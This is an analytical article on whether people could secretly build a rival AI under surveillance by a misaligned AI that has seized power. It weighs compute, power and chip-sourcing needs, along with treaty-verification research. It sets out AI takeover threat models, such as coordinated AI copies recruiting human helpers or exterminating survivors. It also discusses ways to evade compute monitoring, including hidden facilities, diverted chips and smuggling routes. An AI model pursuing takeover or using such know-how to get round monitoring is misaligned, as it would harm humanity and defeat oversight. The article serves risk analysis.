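# Could humans secretly build a rival AI under the surveillance of an AI already in power?

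## The scenario and its assumptions

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. Most research on such systems is about how to keep them from gaining power. A less studied question is what people could do if one already had. The scenario assumes that a misaligned AI (the incumbent) has become the dominant power on Earth, that many humans are still alive and keep some freedom of action, and that a group of them wants to build a second AI (the counter-AI) to oppose or displace it. The group would have to gather chips, electricity, data and skilled people while the incumbent, which has strong reason to stop them, watches networks, supply chains and communications.

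The scenario assumes, rather than predicts, that an AI has taken power. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions the book leaves open. The scenario also assumes that emergency measures against a rogue AI, such as the partial internet shutdowns that the RAND Corporation has weighed, have already failed or were never tried.

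### How an AI could come to dominate

AIs would not need to be much cleverer than people to threaten humanity as a whole, because there could be so many of them. Training a model, the one-off process that produces it, takes far more computing power than running it. Whoever trained the first human-level system could therefore use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, based on figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing such a system would take. That is roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, with the skills of well-paid engineers and scientists, and the copies could earn money to buy more hardware. If they coordinated against people, they could recruit human helpers with promises or threats, acquire property where nobody could switch off their servers, and build robots and weapons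 there. Rival AIs would not protect people if they joined in. The argument assumes that the AIs are hostile and coordinate, and covers only whether such a campaign could succeed, so a reader who doubts either assumption can accept the rest and still think the scenario unlikely.

Such a campaign might end in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world government or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. Bostrom argued that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to stop anyone else from catching up, and that good enough surveillance could then make its position permanent.

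Under the strict definition, a singleton can prevent every threat, so it could stop humans from building a rival AI. The question is open only if the AI in power dominates the world but does not yet have that complete power. Bostrom leaves some room for such cases, remarking that wider use of cryptography could make it harder for strongly centralised singletons to form. He also points out that a machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions and otherwise leaving people alone. Ordinary freedom under such an AI would therefore be poor evidence that it was not watching for attempts to build a rival.

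### Why anyone would be left to resist

The scenario assumes that an AI in power would leave humans alive, and the obvious objection is that it would not. The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that killing people sounds much easier than building a monitoring system that catches every human attempt at a competing superintelligence while the humans try to subvert it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also gives the prevention of competing AIs as a reason why AIs might exterminate humanity.

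Others are less sure. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* allows that a misaligned AI might care at least slightly about human survival, or might expect some other power to reward it for sparing people. It adds that killing large numbers of people could make a takeover easier, and that some AIs might simply want people dead. An AI might also spare people only while they are useful. In one story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the survivors of a global war live under a group of ruling AI systems, which keep them comfortable and entertained while building enough robots to run the economy alone. The AIs then exterminate everyone. The survivors do not see this coming because they no longer have the power to investigate security matters.

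The project depends heavily on why people are still alive. If the incumbent AI needs human labour, its control will have gaps until robots can replace the workers, so the project has to finish before then. An incumbent that spares people out of slight benevolence may have no such gaps, because it could run everything itself and leave humans to live in a kind of reserve.

### Models, weights and computing power

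A modern AI model consists of hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to any input. An automated training process adjusts the weights until the model performs well on enormous quantities of data. Running the finished model takes much less computing than training it, and anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can do it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Examples of these open-weight models from 2025 include DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Copies that people had saved before the takeover could give the counter-AI a starting point.

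Researchers usually measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it involves. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a 4 followed by 24 zeros. Because chips differ in speed, researchers count them in H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to the computing power of an H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training. At full speed, a thousand H100s would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in roughly twelve days. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

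### What the project needs and what counts as success

The project needs computing power, a site with electricity and cooling, training data, people who know how to do the work, and time. Each of the material needs leaves a signature, a physical or documentary trace that distinguishes an AI facility from ordinary activity. Chips appear in sales records, a site draws current and gives off heat, and collecting data creates network traffic. Experts are also easy to notice. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of methods for enforcing AI treaties, includes a proposal to monitor researchers' employment.

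Time differs from the other exposures because it multiplies all of them. The detection rate is the chance per unit of time that the watcher discovers a project that is still hidden. At a rate of 5 percent a month, a project has less than one chance in three of staying hidden for two years.

In this scenario, success means finishing a working, trustworthy AI before the project is discovered. The AI must be capable enough to matter against the incumbent, or building it would not justify the risk. Making it trustworthy may be even harder. Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can adjust a model's weights by hand to give it a particular goal, or say with certainty how it would act in situations unlike its training. A group that used the same methods as the incumbent's makers could repeat their mistake and build a second misaligned AI, which would be a failure even if the project stayed secret.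 Whether a trustworthy rival would then prevail over the incumbent is a separate question.

### Three levels of surveillance

How hard all this would be depends heavily on what the incumbent can see and where it can go.

Under remote surveillance, the incumbent sees satellite images, network traffic and records, but cannot enter sites at will. The research group Epoch AI already does a limited version of this, locating large data centres from satellite images, building permits and company documents. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, its map covered an estimated 15 percent of the AI computing power delivered worldwide as of November 2025. An incumbent could find more, since Epoch AI looked only for the largest and most visible sites and had no access to network traffic. Such traffic can reveal a lot. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie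 and colleagues, 2026) examines the reverse problem of how humans might notice an AI operating outside their control. Of the possible leads, the experts interviewed for it had most confidence in traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. An AI that runs entirely on local machines is much harder to detect from outside, and the same would be true of a counter-AI.

Intrusive surveillance adds the power to inspect any site, read any meter and question any person. The inspectors in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would have a limited form of it, with continuing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten sort detection methods by the permission each requires, which shows where remote surveillance ends and intrusive surveillance begins. A satellite needs nobody's consent, but an aircraft needs access to the airspace and a study of electricity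 use needs the utility's cooperation. An incumbent with intrusive powers would have all of these permissions.

Under embedded surveillance, the incumbent runs the factories, utilities and devices that the project would have to use. If it operates the power company, it can track electricity use without requesting meter readings. Chips could also expose the project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes security features that would make a chip log traces of its own activity, and locked hardware that would block forbidden work. Rival governments would need years of mutual vetting before they trusted such features, but an incumbent that made the chips could build them in without telling anyone.

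A real incumbent might be at different levels in different places. It could be embedded in the industry of rich countries but have little more than satellite pictures of a remote province.

### Evidence from AI treaties

Nobody has ever had to hide a project from a ruling AI, so there is no direct evidence. The closest problem that researchers have examined in detail is how to police a treaty limiting AI development. A government that signs such a treaty and then secretly trains a forbidden model is in much the same position as the builders of a rival AI, and the inspectors play the role of the AI in power. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, for example, bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP, and allows no concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

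Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from forbidden uses, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding chips already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models need less computing, because a small facility looks like any other building. How many chips could escape detection is disputed, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the AI 2040 scenario's forecasters estimate the United States and China could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips.

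The physical findings of this research apply unchanged in the scenario because they don't depend on who is in power. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts and turn it into heat, and only a few very large plants can make advanced chips.

In this literature, however, the party that cheats is usually a state. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) judge that a nation-state could probably hide individual clusters of 5,000 AI chips if it already had the chips. A state owns land and power stations, can refuse overflights, and can punish citizens who reveal its secrets. People living under an incumbent AI may have no government to protect them, or only one that the AI controls, so such a finding is better read as an upper limit on what they could hide.

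The inspectors work under restraints that an AI need not respect. Baker and colleagues design their methods to protect company secrets and personal privacy, and limit them to operations that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to keep governments from prying into consumer hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis, and warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions may constrain inspectors before technical limits do. Both choices are sensible for a treaty, but we can't infer from them where an AI in power would stop looking.

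Human inspectors are also few, and they get tired. Past verification schemes have often relied on random samples partly for this reason, and Bollinger and colleagues found that human operators review an AI agent's work less critically once it has proved useful. A site with 100 H100-equivalents would blend in among mid-size commercial electricity customers, of which there are millions. A screening test that wrongly flagged 1 percent of just one million of them would produce 10,000 addresses to visit, too many for a human inspectorate. An incumbent AI with millions of copies of itself and the right of entry could work through the list. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence collection cheap but will also fill the information environment with disinformation and noise, so even an AI that never tired would have more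 useless material to sift through.

An incumbent AI might act on suspicion without sifting the evidence. Treaty inspectors have to produce evidence that will persuade governments, and others then decide how to respond. An incumbent could cut the power to a suspicious warehouse, and if it were wrong, only an innocent business's output would be lost. Findings about treaty inspection are therefore a better guide to what an incumbent would detect than to what it would miss. If satellites and power records would reveal a facility to human inspectors, an incumbent with the same data would find it too. If human inspectors would miss the facility, there is some reason to think an incumbent limited to remote surveillance would also miss it, but very little reason to think so under intrusive or embedded surveillance.

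An incumbent AI might struggle to replicate the human sources that a treaty relies on to detect cheating. Scher and colleagues count on whistleblowers, mandatory reporting, and the police and intelligence agencies of cooperating states. All of these depend on people who think the treaty is worth defending and on laws that protect them when they speak. Baker and colleagues observe that the value of a whistleblower programme depends on how many accomplices a cheat has and how loyal they are. People conspiring against a hostile AI ought to be more loyal than scientists whose government is breaching a treaty they may support. But the incumbent could use bribes and threats that no treaty would permit.

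## How much computing the project would need

How visible the project is depends largely on how many chips it runs. That number depends on whether the group trains a model from scratch, trains an existing model further, or runs an existing model as it is. Training from scratch could take tens of thousands of chips, while running an existing model could take as few as sixteen.

### From operations to chips and megawatts

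An H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a real training run gets perhaps 40 percent of that. One chip therefore does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which adds up to 2.5 × 10²² over two years without a break. Dividing the total number of operations in a training run by this figure gives the number of chips needed to finish it in two years.

The number of chips determines how much electricity the project would need. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) starts from a server with eight H100s, rated at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 per chip. In practice such servers draw about 80 percent of their rating, or roughly 1 kilowatt per chip. Cooling adds around 60 percent, which brings the total to 1.6 kilowatts per chip.

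| Training run | H100s running for two years | Power, including cooling | A model of roughly this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 400 | 0.64 MW | Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10²⁴) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,000 | 6.4 MW | GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 40,000 | 64 MW | Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) |

Epoch AI estimated the sizes of the named models and labels its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative. The largest run in the table would use as much electricity as 53,000 average American households, which use about 1.2 kilowatts each.

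Parshall estimates that 10²⁷ FLOP would need only about 20,000 chips and 32 megawatts. Parshall also assumes 40 percent utilisation, but uses the H100's peak speed for 8-bit numbers, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second, twice the 16-bit speed. Some developers already train largely in 8-bit numbers, so the saving is achievable, but lower precision can make training unstable, and an inexperienced group might not manage it.

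Even the 40,000-chip figure is optimistic in some ways. It assumes that no chip breaks down, leaves out the overhead of splitting a run among many sites, and covers only the final run. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the big AI companies also use a lot of computing to test training recipes before they commit to a long run. Newer chips would reduce the electricity needed from 64 megawatts to about 38, since on Parshall's figures Nvidia's liquid-cooled GB200 servers use a little over 0.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including cooling.

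### Training from nothing

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP was close to the frontier in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which was trained with about twice that. The first model above 10²⁶ in Epoch AI's records was Grok-3, released by Elon Musk's xAI in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. As of mid-2026, the largest run with a public estimate was for xAI's next model, Grok 4. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extending that trend from Grok 4 gives roughly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the end of 2026, which would take 200,000 H100s and 300 megawatts for two years. This may be too high, since Grok 4 was unusually large for its time, but it shows the scale of computing needed to imitate the leading companies.

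The group might not have to imitate them, because the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to its capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148. Grok 4 used about 86 times as much computing and scores 147, while the original GPT-4 used nearly four times as much and scores 126. Each score is uncertain by several points, but errors of that size can't explain why the models that used so much more computing didn't score much higher. A group with Moonshot's methods and data could in principle train a model like Kimi K2.5 in two years with about 230 H100s, using less than 0.4 megawatts.

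Getting those methods and data is the hard part. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each of those years, and trained small models on selected pairings. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. No experiment used more than 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the ratio might be different for large models. If it holds, a group with the latest recipes but only an old text collection would miss most of the efficiency gains. Some of the efficiency of recent open-weight models may also come from training on the outputs of stronger models, which a hidden project could hardly request from the incumbent.

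### Further training of an existing model

Developers train a modern model in two main stages. In pretraining, which usually takes most of the computing, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Much of the second stage, post-training, is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. A group with saved weights could skip pretraining and use its computing for post-training.

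Training after pretraining can make a model much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. But OpenAI achieved that gain when large-scale reinforcement learning was new. An open-weight model from 2026 has already had this training, so further training by the group would probably add less, except in areas that the original developer had neglected.

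Developers rarely disclose how much computing they use for post-training. If it takes 10% to 100% as much as pretraining, post-training a model like Kimi K2.5 would need between 6 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 25 to 230 H100s for two years, or four times as many for six months. The project could also use chips from companies other than Nvidia. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training that adjusted all the weights of the DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips.

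### Running an existing model

To run a model, the group needs enough memory to hold its weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so it would fit on sixteen H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes between them. With cooling, the chips draw around 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households.

A model performs roughly two operations per active weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion weights at a time, so producing a billion tokens would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations (FLOP). Training the model took about 100,000 times as much. More chips would let the group run more copies but would not make each copy much more capable.

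Existing models can do serious work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge two open-weight models from summer 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its business. In a test included in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 per attack. The same collection includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards trailed the frontier by a year or less.

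An incumbent AI that looked only for large training runs would miss a group that used saved weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* focuses on the size of pretraining runs, because size is sometimes a usable proxy for danger, but warns that future agreements may also have to cover post-training and the running of models.

However, the incumbent can download the same published model and study it for as long as it likes, learning how it reasons and which inputs make it fail. The incumbent would find it harder to prepare for a model that the group had trained itself, or altered heavily and kept secret.

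### How long a run can last

A group in hiding could train with fewer chips by spreading the run over more time, but *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) showed why lengthening a run eventually stops helping. If a team wants the best model it can have by a fixed date, starting earlier gives it more training time, but with older chips, older methods and less money.

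If everything together improves at a continuous rate g, then starting T years early makes each day of training worth less by a factor of e^(−gT). The value of the whole run is proportional to its length times that factor, T × e^(−gT). This rises at first and then falls. Its slope is (1 − gT) × e^(−gT), which reaches zero when T = 1/g. Since improvements in hardware, methods and spending multiply one another, their continuous rates add up, and the longest run worth starting is

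T = 1 / (hardware growth + methods growth + spending growth).

Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement factor, so methods that become three times as efficient every year contribute 1.10. The answer depends heavily on the rates. Sevilla and colleagues used trends up to 2022. In a later update, Epoch AI assumes faster progress in methods and leaves out spending, on the grounds that developers can add newly bought chips during a run. Parshall calculates one figure for current trends and another for a world where a treaty has slowed AI development.

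| Source | Hardware, per year | Methods, per year | Spending, per year | Longest run worth starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | 1.3× | 1.7× | 2.8× | 6.5 months |
| Epoch AI | 1.35× | 3× | left out | 8.6 months |
| Parshall, current trends | 1.37× | 3× | 3.5× | 4.5 months |
| Parshall, under a treaty | 1.06× | 1.5× | 1.03× | 2 years |

The rate for methods is the least certain of these. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay that questions the usual figures, cites three estimates, all between about 3× and 4× a year.

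By the same formula, a two-year run at Epoch AI's rates achieves slightly less than half of what the same money would achieve in a run started 8.6 months before the same finishing date. At Parshall's current rates, the two-year run achieves about a fourteenth of what a rival could achieve by waiting until the last 4.5 months and spending the larger budget available by then. A hidden group that started first could therefore finish with a much weaker model than a rival that started later.

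A faster training run would be easier to detect because it would need more chips and power. To complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 8.6 months, the group would need about 11,000 H100s and 18 megawatts, nearly three times what a two-year run requires.

The formula was meant for companies that can choose when to buy, and a group living under an incumbent may have no such choice. If it has only a fixed stock of chips, waiting won't bring better ones and the stock will lose value with age, so it might as well start immediately and run for as long as it is willing to risk. Whether it can keep up then depends on how fast the incumbent improves. Suppressing human AI research would slow progress in the methods the group could learn from, much as in Parshall's treaty case, but might not slow the incumbent. Two years would then be a reasonable length for the group's run, but far too long for it to keep up with the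 incumbent.

### How fast the frontier is moving

The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the highest score on the capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared on three of the four measures it examined. The exception was a test that allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, 16 more than GPT-5 had reached about a year earlier.

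Pretraining may now be speeding up much more than this. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

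The cause of the change is disputed. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that two years of delayed research and unused computing then arrived all at once. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up and should flatten. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) also sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but expects progress to keep accelerating. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it. OpenAI concedes, however, that its sample of code was small.

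Loss also doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, as Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The 14 points a year is therefore a safer basis for judging how far a finished model would fall behind, though the loss data give some reason to think the true pace could be higher. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models became far more capable with hardly any improvement in pretraining, which is encouraging for a group that plans to train an existing model further.

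### How far open-weight models trail

Most measurements put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on its index, between January and May 2026. These two figures don't match well, because the frontier gains 14 points a year and so takes nearly seven months to gain 8. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared benchmark scores on 3 December and put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months on tasks that take a person 8 to 12 hours.

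Open-weight models seem to lag somewhat further behind closed models in cybersecurity, which would matter a lot in a conflict with a ruling AI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM 5.3 first among open-weight models and level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months.

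These comparisons understate how far behind the group would be, because they use closed models that companies have released. OpenAI's loss record includes an internal model ahead of anything it had made public, and an incumbent would more likely start out as a model like that. After a takeover, nobody would be publishing new open-weight models. If the incumbent kept improving at 14 points a year, the best saved model would trail it by about 36 points after two years, which is about how far the November 2024 version of GPT-4o trails GPT-6 Astra.

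### How strong the counter-AI must be

Such a gap might not be fatal if the group needs the counter-AI only for narrow or defensive work. Many useful jobs, such as protecting the group's own computers, working out how a captured device functions or finding a flaw in a particular program, require a level of ability that doesn't rise when the opponent is cleverer. The group may need to find only one mistake in everything the incumbent has to secure. A weaker model is also quicker to make and probably easier to check, which reduces the risk of building a second misaligned AI.

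The Firefox test partly supports this argument. A model that anyone could download produced working attacks on one of the world's most carefully maintained programs. But it worked from fixes that the browser's developers had already written, so somebody else had found the flaws first. An incumbent that led by half a year or more in cybersecurity could search its own software with better tools than the group has, and install the fixes without publishing them. It could also learn from a first attack and adapt, so a system that worked once might never work again. If the struggle is long and each side has to anticipate the other, the counter-AI probably has to come close to the incumbent's ability.

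Even if the counter-AI came close to the incumbent in ability, the incumbent could run far more copies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the top companies together probably used less than half. An AI that controlled nearly all of it would have several times what any one company had, while a hidden facility would have a few thousand chips at most. The group couldn't plausibly hide enough computing to overpower the incumbent, so its plan would have to rely on a particular weakness. Sixteen chips may be enough if an existing model can exploit that weakness, but if finding it takes a model near the frontier, the group would need the 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP of a large training run, unless better methods reduce that figure.

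## Obtaining chips when the adversary controls manufacturing

The group needs between 16 and about 40,000 chips, depending on its plan. If the incumbent controls the chip factories, the group has to build its own factory, divert new chips on their way to a permitted buyer, or gather chips that people owned before the takeover.

### How an AI chip gets made

Nvidia designs its chips, but other companies manufacture them. Its engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software. MacroPolo, a former think tank on the Chinese economy, names Cadence and Synopsys as the critical suppliers of this software. A factory then prints the circuits in layers onto silicon discs called wafers. The finest patterns require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and each one costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. Epoch AI estimates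 that the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90 percent of the world's most advanced fabrication.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside it that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it. TSMC then joins the processor and the memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging.

Diverted packaging capacity or memory would be easier to notice than diverted wafers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four leading American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11 percent of the most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, because phones, computers and networking equipment need them too. They also took 80 to 85 percent of TSMC's advanced packaging and, in the second half of 2025, nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. A few missing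 wafers might pass as phone chips, but anyone ordering this memory almost certainly wants it for AI. The three memory makers are also effectively sold out, so an unexplained order would take supply from a customer who would notice.

A chip's processor leaves the fabrication line about 16 weeks before the finished product ships, and packaging happens about 8 weeks before shipment. By the time a buyer receives the chip, several companies have had records of its parts for months.

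After packaging, assemblers such as Supermicro and Dell build the chips into servers, usually eight to a server, and sell them to hundreds of customers, often through distributors. This makes it much harder to tell who has which chip.

### An independent factory

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a factory capable of making frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build secretly today. They expect this to remain true for some years.

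China's experience supports them. It has spent heavily on its own chip industry, in the open and with the resources of a large state, yet MacroPolo describes its leading manufacturer, SMIC, as limited to an older generation of technology. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counted 22 notable models developed entirely in China whose training hardware was public, of which only two had been trained on Chinese chips. Developers have since done more with Huawei's chips, but a hidden group would have none of the advantages that made this possible.

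A factory with older machines could make slower chips, but the group would need more of them and more electricity to run them. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that even if better methods one day make small factories useful, a factory will remain larger and easier to find than the computing site it supplies. The group would have to hide both, so it would almost certainly have to use chips that somebody else had made.

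### How much of the world's stock can be traced

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership data to estimate how many chips could be missing. Of the 20.2 million chips produced by the end of 2025, Epoch AI attributed 15.7 million to particular companies and another 1.12 million to buyers in China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

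The units they call chips are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which matches their total.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* traces chips to their owners through estimates rather than by following individual chips, and it doesn't cover where the chips are. Epoch AI estimated total sales from the makers' revenue and typical prices, then divided them among the large customers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending. It finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 percent of the total, or about 14.3 million H100-equivalents. Adding roughly 850,000 for the cloud company CoreWeave and 550,000 for xAI gives 15.7 million, so the traced stock appears to be the holdings of these seven companies.

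The missing chips, about a million H100-equivalents, still put a rough limit on undeclared compute, meaning AI chips whose existence, location or use is unknown to whoever is monitoring. Nobody could hide all of them in one building, since at 1.6 kilowatts per chip they would draw 1,600 megawatts. But the largest project considered here needs only 40,000 chips, or 4 percent of the total missing, so counting chips can't rule it out.

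The limit is also less firm than it looks, because traced chips are not always where their owners say they are. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The count leaves out unsold stock too, and Nvidia alone held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025. The world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, and if it tripled again with the same share missing, three million H100-equivalents would be unaccounted for.

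All these figures come from public information. Most of the 3.36 million chips probably belong to ordinary cloud companies that Epoch AI has had no reason to list. An incumbent with access to Nvidia's order books, the assemblers' shipping lists and every country's customs records would start with a much smaller gap, and the chips that remained unexplained would mostly be ones with false paperwork.

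### Smuggling to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have evaded the rules ever since, often with false paperwork. This smuggling is the best available test of whether people can move large numbers of AI chips without permission.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate the amount smuggled by the end of 2025. The first starts with the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted from legitimate channels, and adjusts that total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the likely number of sellers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (about 200 to 12,000), and adds an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. Epoch AI then averages the two results, giving more weight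 to the first.

CNAS made an earlier estimate for 2024 alone. It modelled two routes: shell companies that bought small quantities from resellers, and front cloud companies that ordered large quantities from server builders. In a third estimate, Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure through 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
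| ChinaTalk | to end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diversions | to end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resales | to end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | to end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

In the combined median estimate, smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's computing power. The estimates agree reasonably well, but this supports them less than it would if they were independent, because Epoch AI's market model borrows its method and some of its numbers from CNAS. The least certain input is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Nobody has measured this share for chips, so Epoch AI assumes 25 percent, with a range from 10 to 80, partly by analogy with tax evasion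 and corporate fraud.

Documents that name particular chips show far smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought between July 2025 and January 2026, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. If the chips in those shipments cost about the same per chip, the two searches found roughly 500 chips in total, around a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. It also examined Megaspeed's ownership, but did not establish how many of the company's imports had reached China.

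The trade's existence is no longer disputed. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath* (Tangermann, 2026) treats this as an admission that Nvidia itself had smuggled chips, which goes well beyond the words quoted.

How easily the group could do the same depends on how many chips it wants. One Chinese seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, so the 25 to 230 needed for two years of post-training would have been an ordinary purchase. Training a model at 10²⁶ FLOP would take 4,000 chips, close to the largest deals that individual brokers have described. Obtaining 40,000 would require a diversion on the scale of those alleged against Megaspeed and against the Supermicro employees whom US prosecutors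 accuse of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Those two cases make up almost 90 percent of the alleged diversions in Epoch AI's list, and both were discovered. Small deals may well escape notice more often, but a list of discovered cases can't show how many did.

### Why smuggling worked, and what an incumbent would change

Smugglers had to deceive American officials but had little to fear once the chips reached China, where selling them is legal. Buyers there could seek them openly. Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for the data company WireScreen and found notices on official military procurement sites that named Nvidia products.

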